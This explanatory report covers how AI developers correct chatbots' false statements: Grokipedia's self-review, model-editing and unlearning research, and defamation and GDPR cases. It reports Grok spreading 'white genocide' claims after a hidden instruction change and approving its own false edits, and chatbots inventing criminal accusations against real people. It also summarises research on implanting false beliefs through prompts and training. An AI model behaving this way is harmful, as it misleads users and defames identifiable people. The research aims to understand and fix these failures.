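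xAI had a much easier correction to make in May 2025 and still didn't make it. Grok had begun telling users of the social network X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to questions about something else entirely. xAI explained that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, which directed it to give a specific response on "a political topic". It promised closer monitoring and began publishing the instructions. But it didn't name the topic in its explanation, let alone say which of Grok's statements were false. Here there was one claim, repeated in public to many people, and a single post could have corrected it.

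### Grokipedia's edit requests

Grokipedia is the nearest thing any large developer has to a corrections log. xAI launched it in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, with about 885,000 articles that Grok had written or adapted. Readers can't edit an article, but they can highlight a passage and suggest a change. Grok approves or rejects each suggestion, and each article has a public list of suggestions and outcomes.

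*Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) cites a finding by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, that the median suggested edit to Grokipedia at first got a decision in about three minutes. The centre reported in CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) that Grok accepted 70% of the suggestions that came from people. In a larger, later sample of 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 pages, DiResta and Robertson found that 97% were labelled as factual updates, and that Grok had accepted 76.5% of these before reviewing stopped in April 2026.

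These rates are far higher than the roughly 3% that Maier found for errors reported to newspapers, but the comparison makes Grokipedia look better than it should. Many of the suggestions would have added recent news to an article that was accurate when Grok wrote it. Thirteen people made 42.6% of the human suggestions, and they probably learned what Grok would accept. Most importantly, neither study checked whether the accepted changes were true, and a reviewer could have a high acceptance rate because it approves plausible falsehoods.

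Grok also reviews its own suggestions, which by early 2026 made up more than three-quarters of the total. It rejected about a third of them. CJR describes one sensible rejection, in which Grok decided that a congresswoman's refusal to give a television interview was too minor to include in her article. But the day after the American government released a batch of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok suggested adding to Musk's article that the files had never mentioned Musk. That batch mentioned him several times. An independent reviewer might make mistakes too, but would be less likely to miss the same errors as whoever wrote the sentence.

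The reviews stopped around 24 April 2026 without any announcement. DiResta and Robertson tested the system by suggesting an easy update, that SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had sold shares to the public in June. Other readers had already suggested it, and all the requests were still waiting. The sample contained 13,002 suggestions that had received no decision by August. The researchers also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after the reviews stopped and found no changes to the text of any article.

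The log had become unreliable before that. Each suggestion is linked to a highlighted passage, and a mass rewrite in March seems to have broken many of these links. The software then changed the status of suggestions that Grok had accepted to "rejected", with the message "Highlighted section not found". In the article about the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten accepted suggestions were marked as rejected, although the article still seemed to include the changes. A correction that The New York Times printed in 1972 still reads the same today, but this log's entries can change without explanation, so it is of little use as a record.

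Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026) that Grokipedia began updating again in late September. He counted 32 errors in its article about him and thought Grok had made up seven of them. A second article gave him a 19-year career in minor league baseball before journalism, because Grok had merged him with a player of the same name who died in 2002. Both articles carried the label "fact-checked by Grok". Adair found no errors in Wikipedia's much shorter article about him.

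The baseball story is the same kind of error as the false summary about MacIsaac. It stayed on Grokipedia for a year, although anyone could have reported it. Grokipedia has more than six million articles, most of them rarely read, so it can't rely on readers to notice each mistake. Other AI systems also cite it, most often ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, so an error can mislead people who have never visited the site.

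### Records kept by outsiders

No large developer appears to publish a dated list of its chatbot's false statements with corrections. People outside the companies keep some records. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which a non-profit runs. Anyone can submit a report of harm or near-harm involving AI, usually a news article, and editors group reports of the same event under one numbered incident. Because the database covers many companies, researchers can use it to look for patterns in similar failures.

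The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that relies much more on software. *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods*, a typical entry, describes conservative activist Robby Starbuck's lawsuit against Google over claims by its AI systems that he had committed sexual assault and had links to white supremacy. AI wrote the summary and the explanation of why the case counts as an incident, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's content as its official view.

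The explanation first says that Google's systems "allegedly" produced the false statements, but then treats the harm as established, partly because a court has let the lawsuit proceed. A court can do that without deciding whether the allegations are true. The entry is adequate for finding news coverage, but someone who had read the claims about Starbuck would need better evidence to know what to believe.

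Both records also depend heavily on journalists. A false answer about a well-known activist or musician gets into the news and then into a database. A wrong date in a private chat almost never makes the news, and if the developer fixes it without announcing the fix, outsiders have nothing to record.

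## How does a correction get into an AI system, and does it last?

A developer can fix a false answer in six ways: correct the web page behind it, change the index of documents that the system searches, change the instructions the model receives, filter the output, train the model further, or edit its weights directly. The first four are quick and can work very well, but they last only while someone maintains them. The last two change the model's weights, and in published tests many such repairs failed when someone asked the question differently, while some damaged the rest of the model.

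| Place of repair | When it takes effect | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Source page | When a search next finds the corrected page, sometimes within days | Copies on other sites |
| Retrieval index | When the operator updates the index | Whether the bad document still turns up |
| Instruction | From the next answer | Whether the correction survives a challenge |
| Output filter | From the next answer | Harmless uses of the blocked words |
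| Further training | After a training run | Rephrased questions and unrelated knowledge |
| Direct weight edit | After a calculation for each fact | The same, again after every batch of edits |

### Correcting what the system reads

Changing the source page is the easiest repair, but it only helps if the page is wrong, and in Ashley MacIsaac's case it presumably wasn't. Fact-checkers instead publish a new page that contradicts the false claim.

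Full Fact's trial found 39 major errors, 33 in answers given before it published the relevant fact check and six in answers given afterwards. Five of those six were old errors that persisted. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, still described real footage of a market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. The sixth was a new mistake by Grok about Zohran Mamdani. Some answers improved within days, and the improved answers often cited Full Fact's article, which suggests that the chatbots had found it by searching and that their weights hadn't changed. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of answers it checked, so we can't calculate an error rate.

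Google retested the claims on the Gemini website and reported that Gemini consistently debunked them. But Google ran this test after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when chatbots could already find the fact checks online, so the result doesn't show what Gemini would have answered earlier. OpenAI objected, more convincingly, that the prompts linked to social media posts instead of including the pictures or videos, so ChatGPT may not have been able to see them.

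Publishing an accurate page doesn't remove the false ones, which AI systems can still cite. One Gemini model correctly answered that there were no reports of Prince William challenging the mayor of London, but then claimed that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs. It supported this claim with links to the kind of fake news articles that Full Fact often debunks.

The operator of a search tool can go further and remove a bad document from the index, or attach a warning to it. Retracted scientific papers are a good test, because a retraction is a formal, public correction. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) describes a test of four AI research tools with questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. In June 2025 Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit five, all without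 noting the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, including Retraction Watch, a hand-compiled database. In a repeat test that August, it cited only five of the papers.

Consensus had fixed most errors of one type in about two months by improving its data. Gaps in the retraction lists may explain the five papers that remained. Ivan Oransky, who co-founded Retraction Watch, doesn't call its list comprehensive, because nobody has the resources to build one that is accurate and complete. Publishers also label retracted papers inconsistently, which makes them harder for software to find.

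*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Hammer, 2026) tested nine free tools in the summer of 2025, asking each one five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight of the papers. Three tools built for research, including the July version of Consensus, didn't do this for any paper. The marking was strict, since an answer that called a retracted paper "heavily criticized" counted as wrong. That seems fair, because a reader couldn't tell from those words that the journal had withdrawn the paper.

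Keeping retracted papers out of an index does not help when a user uploads one as a PDF, a problem the librarian Aaron Tay discusses in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*.

If the index contains the right document, models make good use of it, though finding it seems to be harder than using it. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study of 15 models and more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. Each model had to predict which of six ratings PolitiFact had chosen. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best set-up scored 0.90 when the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, and 0.27 without them. The summaries presumably gave the verdicts away, so the task was close to looking up the answers. With ordinary web search, OpenAI's models improved moderately and Google's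 rarely found a relevant page.

### Instructions and filters

A developer can also write the correction into the instructions that the model receives before the user's question. This takes effect at once, but the model may drop the correction when challenged. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this method with false claims, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They had an AI write 20 persuasive instructions for each claim and used the most effective one. Given these instructions, Llama 3.3 70B applied the claims in related tasks but often abandoned them when a second model argued against them.

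A true correction might last longer than a false one, because more of the model's training text would match it. That advantage disappears if most websites repeat the false version.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that when a small model went along with a claim from its instructions, it almost always cited the instructions as the source. They counted this as a failure because they wanted the model to treat the claim as its own knowledge. This would help with public correction, because users would learn that the answer was based on a notice from the developer.

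Instructions can also affect unrelated answers, as they did when Grok kept bringing up South Africa. A developer with thousands of corrections couldn't include them all with every question, so it would have to use retrieval to find the relevant ones each time.

An output filter blocks answers that contain certain words. At the start of December 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that it couldn't write the name "David Mayer". Cuthbertson (2024) reported in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* that it returned an error message and ended the chat. According to 404 Media, typing the name anywhere in a prompt or asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left had the same effect. The names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, also ended the chat.

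Willison (2024) lists three more blocked names and notes that many of the six belonged to people who had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor about whom ChatGPT had invented lurid stories. The names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API for developers, so the block must have been in the ChatGPT app, not the model, and any false claims in the model's weights would have remained.

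OpenAI said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer, according to ZME Science. Mind Matters quotes a TechCrunch report in which OpenAI confirmed that this was an internal privacy tool. The company soon lifted the block, but MSPoweruser's *OpenAI's ChatGPT patches issue that mistakenly censors "David Mayer" name* still described the cause as unclear. It was never obvious which David Mayer the tool was protecting, so conspiracy theories spread.

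The filter affected many people unconnected to any complaint. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer, for example, couldn't get ChatGPT to sort a class list (AI Incident Database, 2024). Someone could also stop ChatGPT from reading a web page by adding a blocked name to it. For Hood, the filter would have removed everything true about him along with the invented stories, and people who had already read the stories wouldn't have learned that they were false. A filter that looked for the false claim instead of the name would do less harm, but it would have to recognise the claim in any wording.

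### Putting a correction into the weights

Further training can teach a model a new fact by showing it many texts that treat the fact as true. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 AI-written documents for each claim, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The model kept treating most of the claims as true under hostile questioning and when told to doubt them. The exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. This is encouraging for correcting models, because true facts should be easier to teach than absurd ones.

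The method is laborious for a single correction, and it has side effects. When trained without the ordinary web pages, the model mentioned the new claim in answers to unrelated questions. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on a single false claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts. The models' scores on standard tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer that ran only those tests would miss this problem.

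Sutradhar and Roger also trained one model to accept whatever claim appeared in a marked place in its instructions. After training on 10,000 claims, it acted on 86% of new claims when answering simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model. Corrections would then require much less training, because one training run could serve for all of them. But such a model accepts false claims as readily as true ones, so the developer would have to control who could write in the marked place.

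A developer might instead train the model to forget the false claim. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tried this with 141 claims from 91 retracted papers. They divided differently worded questions about the claims into two sets, and trained a small model called OLMo to stop giving the old answers to one set. The share of old answers fell from 88% to 45% on that set, but only from 85% to 78% on the other. When they trained on the other set instead, more of the forgetting carried over, but not all of it.

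One method did remove most of the old answers to both sets from another model, Llama, but Llama's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 65% to 51%. Even perfect forgetting wouldn't correct a model, because the model would lose the false claim without learning the true one.

Direct editing changes a small number of weights without retraining the model. Many editing programs first locate the weights that seem to matter most for a fact, such as where Barack Obama was born, and then adjust them until the model gives the new answer. Early results looked nearly perfect, partly because the tests were too easy. One common test supplies the opening words of the right answer while the model is generating its own. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared scores from such tests with scores from a more realistic one, after a single edit. On one set of questions, the success rate fell from 96%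 to 74% for an editing method called ROME and from 97% to 29% for another called MEND.

Repeated edits are much more destructive. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) applied a long series of edits to several models. The table gives scores out of 100 for a small DeepSeek reasoning model. ROME and AlphaEdit change the model's weights, while SCR retrieves the new facts from a store of texts without changing them.

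| Method | Edited facts | Rephrased questions | Unrelated facts | Reasoning from the new facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 3 | 3 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46 | 35 | 8 | 7.6 |
| SCR (retrieval) | 90 | 90 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

The unedited model scored only 15.5 on unrelated facts, and AlphaEdit cut that score by about half. But AlphaEdit preserved the model's mathematical ability after 100 edits, while ROME reduced it almost to zero. Retrieval performed best by a wide margin. It also made new facts faster to add, but slowed the answers.

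Ren and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the damage. At each layer of a model, a word becomes a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of directions. The points vary widely along some directions and hardly at all along others. An edit pushes them all slightly, and its relative effect along any one direction is

relative change = √n × |c| / σ

where c is the size of the push and σ/√n is the normal spread of the points along that direction in a sample of n inputs. If σ is tiny, even a small push is huge compared with the normal spread. In one layer of Llama 3.1, σ was about 128 million times larger for the widest direction than for the narrowest. The researchers call this a hypothesis that others could still disprove. Their own data give it mixed support, since larger relative changes went with worse results for ROME but not clearly for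 AlphaEdit.

Newer editing methods keep working through slightly more edits. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) reports that one such method's overall score on a Llama model fell from 67% after 20 edits to 59% after 40. A developer with hundreds of millions of users would soon need to make more than 40 corrections.

All these experiments used models far smaller than the ones behind the main chatbots, and the developers may have better, unpublished methods. Still, the results make it plausible that OpenAI couldn't cleanly correct one fact about a person in ChatGPT's weights. That wouldn't justify leaving the error alone, because the system can retrieve a correction without any change to its weights.

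### Corrections that never reach the training data

Developers would need fewer repairs if they trained on corrected text. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) checked whether EurlexResources, a public dataset for training legal models, includes corrections to EU laws. When the European Union finds a mistake in a published law, it issues a corrigendum, a separate notice giving the correct text, and leaves the original publication unchanged. Gracia collected corrigenda to the French, Italian and English versions of EU laws and searched the dataset for the corrected passages. Of the 2,082 corrections the search could test, 1,989 (95.5%) were missing, and the dataset still contained the errors.

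That figure is so high because the dataset's builders seem to have collected the laws as first published. Gracia found no corrigenda in the files checked for them. Many of the errors matter. In a random sample of 100 corrections, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Excluding the scope changes, which are the most debatable, leaves 20. One French text on the working hours of road transport staff gives the minimum time employers must keep records as one year instead of two.

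At least 124 of the 1,764 errors also appeared uncorrected in a large collection of web pages, 113 of them on websites that the EU doesn't run and can't fix. A dataset of scientific papers contained about 12,200 retracted ones, and for 79% of these it included no notice of the retraction.

Gracia then wrote 59 questions about serious corrections and put them to five open models, which could not look anything up. Of the 295 answers, 57% gave neither the error nor the correction. Of the other 127, 45% gave the error, and the largest models did no better than the smallest. Only one answer was that the model did not know.

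When Gracia showed the models both versions side by side, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. When Gracia labelled one passage as the original text and the other as a corrigendum, each with its date, the four larger models chose the corrected version 99–100% of the time and the smallest chose it 65% of the time. The labels made this an easy test, but software that works with corrected documents could supply the same labels.

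These findings warrant caution. Chatbots with web search might do better, and 59 questions is a small sample, so the true share of erroneous answers could plausibly lie between 31% and 60%. Claude did all the classifying and judging, and a law student reviewed only the examples. Six of the study's quality checks failed, and the 95.5% figure depends on a search rule that Gracia changed after one of those failures. Gracia co-founded Loxyn, which develops the study's measuring tool. However, Gracia registered the plans in advance, published the data and reported the failures.

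The study doesn't show that the dataset caused the wrong answers. Gracia expected a legal model trained partly on this data to prefer the erroneous passages more strongly than its base model did, but it didn't.

A model may not learn a correction even when it reaches the training data. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open models without web access about 161 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models answered that 82% to 88% had not been retracted. When they did recognise a retraction, they often invented the reason.

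The models rarely made the opposite mistake, falsely claiming a retraction in 55 of about 49,000 usable answers about sound papers. The retractions had therefore left a weak trace in the weights.

Users who don't ask about retraction are even less likely to hear of it. Khedkar's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* describes an earlier study by Thelwall's team in which none of ChatGPT's 6,510 assessments of 217 retracted or otherwise problematic papers mentioned a retraction. When the team asked whether specific claims from retracted papers were true, ChatGPT called a claim false only 1% of the time. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites another study in which three chatbots used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell papers in their answers.

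Gracia proposes that every corrected document carry a machine-readable label pointing to the correction. Much of the information already exists. The EU's legal website links laws to their corrected versions, the editors of internet standards publish their corrections in a form that software can read, and Crossref, a registry of scholarly papers, does the same for retractions. Builders of datasets could use these labels to replace, flag or drop the faulty text. Nobody has shown that a label in the training data works as well as one in the prompt, but replacing the text would avoid that question. Software has much more difficulty identifying a correction that a newspaper adds as an ordinary sentence at the foot of an article.

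### Testing a repair

A correct answer to the complainant's original question is weak evidence that a developer's repair worked, because a model can correct a false claim when asked about it directly and still accept it during a task. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false statements, first alone and then as part of a routine writing task. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the statements on their own but only 10% in a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 99% to 68%, and the best model, Qwen3.5-Plus, from 99% to 80%.

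The test was harsh because the tasks discouraged comments that the user hadn't asked for, and the researchers tried up to ten versions of a task for each statement, which gave the models more chances to fail. But people do give chatbots instructions like these. A chatbot might tell one user that MacIsaac has no convictions for sex offences, and help another write a letter cancelling his concert on the grounds that he does.

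The facts were still stored in the models. In a smaller Qwen model, the internal representation of the false statement was almost identical whether or not the model went on to correct it. Strengthening an internal signal associated with correcting raised the model's correction rate in tasks from 0% to 58%. So fixing some false answers requires changing how the model responds, because new information won't fix them.

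A test of a correction should therefore include tasks as well as questions, and ask the questions in several forms. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited a model to answer a question with "DC Universe", but it chose the old answer, "New Gods", when they offered it both. The tester should also ask the chatbot whether it is sure, since corrections that come from instructions tend to fail when it is asked this.

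Testing in one language isn't enough. Each of Gracia's corrigenda fixes only one language version of a law, so someone who asked about the record-keeping rule in English might never see the error in the French version. Testing in one language could also miss a false story that circulates mainly in one country.

Repeated testing matters because chatbots vary their answers. Hammer asked every question twice, and the second answer changed the mark in 3% to 25% of cases, depending on the tool. If a chatbot gives a false answer once in 20 attempts on average, ten attempts will miss it about 60% of the time, even if the developer has fixed nothing. It takes about 60 correct answers in a row, each in a new chat, to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%.

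The tester also has to check whether the correction damaged other answers, by asking about people with the same name and about related facts that should not have changed. The David Mayer filter would have failed the same-name check. That filter affected the ChatGPT app but not the developer channel, so the test should cover every product in which the model answers questions.

An error can return after a model passes a test for it, because developers keep replacing their models. Edits to the old model's weights won't carry over to a new one, which may learn the error again if the error is still in its training data. To catch bugs that return, programmers typically keep a test for every bug they fix and rerun it before each release. An AI developer could do the same with corrected errors, and a public log could record the date and model version of the latest test.

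## When can the law make an AI developer correct a false statement?

Developers mostly fix false answers voluntarily. Courts and privacy regulators can sometimes force them to, but almost only when the false statement is about an identifiable person or company. Even then, the usual result is a payment or an order to stop repeating the claim. No court appears to have ordered an AI developer to tell the public that its system was wrong.

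### What libel law did for newspapers

Libel law lets people sue over published false statements that damage their reputation. Most American states also have retraction statutes, which encourage newspapers to correct errors quickly by reducing the damages they owe if they do. In California, someone who learns of a libel in a newspaper has 20 days to demand a correction. If the paper publishes one within three weeks, about as conspicuously as the original, the person can recover only proven financial losses, not damages for harm to their reputation.

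A newspaper can still refuse to correct anything. The statutes only offer it a bargain, as Irish law did with press council membership.

The bargain makes sense if people who complain mostly want the record corrected. *Libel Law and the Press* (1987), by Randall Bezanson, Gilbert Cranberg and John Soloski of the University of Iowa, tested this through interviews in the 1980s with people who had sued American news organisations. About half had contacted the news organisation before they saw a lawyer, and most of those had wanted a correction, retraction or apology. Nearly three-quarters of the plaintiffs said one would have satisfied them. Many thought the newsroom had treated them rudely or indifferently, which had helped them decide to sue.

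Most of these plaintiffs lost, and many said they would sue again, which suggests that money wasn't their main motive, even if they may remember caring more about the truth than they did.

California's statute protects news publications and broadcasters, so a chatbot's developer probably can't use it. The Uniform Correction or Clarification of Defamation Act, a 1993 model law that a few states have adopted in some form, covers anyone who publishes. It requires a correction to refer to the false statement and be likely to reach substantially the same audience. Fixing the chatbot without telling anyone would meet neither condition. If the statement appeared in a private chat, a developer could meet the second condition more easily than a newspaper can, because it may still know which account received the answer.

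### A duty to block after a complaint

Libel suits usually depend on whether the publisher was at fault. This is harder to show for a chatbot's developer than for a newspaper, because the developer normally doesn't know what the chatbot has told someone until a complaint arrives, whereas an editor has read the article. In the United States, public figures have to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Private individuals usually have to prove only carelessness.

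In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), the law professor Eugene Volokh proposed that once someone has told an AI company that its system is making a specific false claim about them, the company should have to take reasonable steps to block that claim or face liability for repeating it, because it now knows about the error. In one of Volokh's tests, ChatGPT invented a guilty plea and supported it with a made-up quotation attributed to Reuters. Volokh thought a company could block such a claim by checking the chatbot's output, without retraining the model.

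Volokh's proposal works well for an invented quotation, because the company can search for the article and find that it doesn't exist. It works less well when the facts are in dispute. Someone with a real criminal conviction could also send a notice, and a company worried about damages may find it cheaper to block the claim than to investigate. ChatGPT's filter on the name David Mayer showed how crude such blocking can be. The proposal also wouldn't inform people who have already read the false claim.

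American internet companies often escape libel suits through Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. Volokh argued that Section 230 doesn't cover false statements a chatbot makes up, because the company's own software composes them.

### The publishers in Munich

A German case shows in unusual detail what happened after a complaint. On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for Verlagshaus24, the online shop of a Munich publishing house, together with "Betrugsmasche" (scam), a word that Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It accused the firm of luring customers into subscriptions without their knowledge and of changing its name to avoid identification, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. A search six days later produced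 similar accusations and a new one about bills for "Premium Gold packages" after phone calls that many people couldn't remember.

The publishing house and a subsidiary asked a regional court, LG München I (2026), for an urgent injunction, saying that Google's AI had mixed them up with other companies. The first source the overviews cited was a law firm's warning about other businesses, which didn't mention the publishers. The false summary about Ashley MacIsaac had a similar cause.

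The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February and emailed a copy. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they used to resend the complaint. The publishers say another search on 10 February still produced much the same accusations. Google asked for more information on 24 February.

Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the shop with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. This is better than most silent fixes because anyone who searched again would find the true explanation, but they still wouldn't learn that Google had made the accusations itself.

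#### Why the court held Google responsible

Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information. For that reason, German courts have long required search engines to act only after someone points out an obvious violation of the law. Google said the complaint hadn't shown one, and cited bad customer reviews of the shop.

On 28 May the court rejected this defence and treated the overviews as Google's own statements. It noted that Google's software had written them in its own words, arranged them under its own headings and added advice. Above all, they contained accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google could have compared the overviews with those pages without contacting anyone, but hadn't done so even after the complaint. The court also saw less need for leniency because people can search the internet without AI Overviews.

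If Google weren't responsible, the publishers might have had nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked websites had never accused them of anything. This is the most persuasive argument, and it would apply equally to MacIsaac, whom only Google had accused.

Google also argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court compared these users to people who read only a newspaper's front page. German courts hold a newspaper responsible for a headline that makes a self-contained false statement, even if the article inside corrects it. The court added that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

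The court put the burden on Google to prove that the most damaging factual claims were probably true, and a few anonymous reviews weren't enough. IPSO took a similar approach in the Telegraph case. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the publishers in the Google case also submitted an affidavit from the German publishers' and booksellers' association that they had no link to the other companies, and Google didn't seriously contest it.

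#### What the injunction does

The injunction forbids Google to repeat eight accusations about the publishing house and seven about its subsidiary. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and the order isn't limited to Germany. The accusations had already disappeared, but LG München I still found an injunction necessary because Google hadn't made a binding promise, backed by a penalty, not to repeat them, and its software might produce them again. That worry is reasonable, since chatbots often vary their answers.

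The publishers lost on two points. One was the claim that they worked with a debt collector, which the court didn't consider damaging enough to put the burden of proof on Google. The other was the claim that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way. The court held that neither overview contained this statement, which seems to be a mistake, because the first overview ends with nearly those words.

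The court left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, since the publishers had complained twice. It rejected Google's view that a complaint counts only if the violation is obvious. The court's approach is workable for corrections, because someone who reports a false claim only has to prompt a comparison with the sources. A duty to check every overview in advance would be much more demanding. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* points out that the safest way to meet it would be to say nothing negative about anyone, which would make the software useless to somebody asking whether an email is a scam.

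The ruling is provisional, and a full trial could reach a different result. Google called the errors "specific and narrow" and said it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). It had a month to appeal. TCI Law didn't know whether it had done so, and no appeal ruling appears to have followed.

Other German courts have reached different results in related cases, though their decisions don't necessarily conflict. On 1 June 2026 a Berlin court considered overviews that named cheap imitations of a company's perfumes. It decided that Google hadn't used the company's trademarks as its own, partly because the overviews closely followed the linked search results, according to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026). In 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could be liable if an overview about a medical procedure was false, but found that the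 text wasn't false when read in full, PPC Land reported. German courts seem more likely to treat an overview as Google's statement the more it adds to its sources.

### American libel cases against AI developers

No American court appears to have held an AI developer liable for libel. In the first major ruling, *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court found for the developer in May 2025. ChatGPT had told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The journalist soon worked out that this was false and didn't publish it. The court held that a reasonable reader wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings, and that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had been harmed.

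Walters had never asked OpenAI for a correction, and under Georgia's retraction statute that alone barred him from recovering punitive damages. The case shows that a law written for publishers can help an AI developer, but it doesn't establish what a developer has to do once someone complains.

In August 2024 Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, found that Meta's chatbot was falsely placing him at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He told Meta, and sued in April 2025 after false claims about him resurfaced. Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta executive, then publicly apologised to him and acknowledged that an earlier fix hadn't dealt with the underlying problem. His apology came closer to a public correction than anything a court has ordered from an AI developer. Meta settled in August 2025, and Starbuck became an adviser to the company on political bias in its AI. Few people whom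 a chatbot describes falsely can expect a similar outcome, and because the case settled, there is no ruling for them to rely on.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025. According to PPC Land, Google's AI had falsely said that the state's attorney general was suing the company, which blames this for lost customers. Google has said it acted quickly once it learned of the problem, but The New York Times found in November 2025 that one search about complaints against the company still brought up the invented lawsuit. If a court treats Wolf River as a private company, Wolf River would have to prove only that Google was careless. The case could therefore show how well a developer has to check its corrections, though there is no ruling on that yet.

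#### An apology, then more errors

James Keene's case against Google concerns a correction that allegedly failed. Keene went undercover in prison to get a confession from a suspected serial killer, a story dramatised in the television series *Black Bird*. He alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. The error presumably came from mixing him up with the man he informed on. He complained to Google twice that month and again after another false statement in June.

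Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports Keene's claim that Google apologised privately and blamed an unknown error by its AI. More than a year later, on 15 June 2026, another overview allegedly stated that he was serving a life sentence in North Carolina. In September a federal judge in Illinois let part of the case continue. Google had argued that its warning about possible mistakes meant the overviews weren't statements of fact, but the judge found that the two sides disputed whether the warning had appeared.

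If Keene is right, the apology didn't help anyone else who had seen the overview. Google has not yet had to prove its side, and some of the later statements aren't clearly the same error. One overview called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin", which exaggerates a real drug case, whereas the life sentence was someone else's.

#### Can ignored complaints prove malice?

Starbuck's second suit, against Google, raises this question. He alleges that in December 2023 Google's chatbot Bard falsely linked him to a white supremacist. He complained on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and an employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department received two more complaints from him, on 31 July and 12 August 2025. He is suing over 22 statements from the following two months, including claims that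 he abused a nonexistent ex-wife and shot a man in the leg. Google doesn't contend that the statements are true.

In July 2026, the judge in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* refused Google's request to dismiss the case. Adams (2026) explained that the complaints may have identified the same false statements and reached the people responsible for them. If those people could have stopped the statements and did nothing, that would be evidence of actual malice.

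This is Volokh's argument in practice, but the ruling gives it only limited support, because at this stage a plaintiff in Delaware only has to describe a case that could possibly succeed. The judge hadn't seen the letters and didn't know which statements they listed. Google objected that its lawyers don't control what its AI produces, and that Starbuck hadn't explained how Google could have fixed the problem. The judge left the first objection for later and found no authority requiring Starbuck to explain a fix at the outset. Whether an AI's answer can be libellous also remains open, because Google accepted that it can for the purposes of its motion.

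Some of Starbuck's evidence is weak. He says Google's AI output a confession that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 people and was deliberately biased against people like him. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, calls this theory "sensational", as did Judge Adams, who allowed it because it was at least possible that the AI had this information. That is very unlikely, because a chatbot generates a confession the same way it generates a false accusation, and nothing in that process gives it access to Google's records.

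Starbuck can now ask for the records, which may show how Google internally handles complaints about false answers. That would be useful to know even if he loses the case.

### The right to accurate personal data

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that handle personal data to take every reasonable step to keep it accurate. People can demand that an organisation correct false data about them without undue delay, even if the error, such as a wrong date of birth, doesn't damage anyone's reputation.

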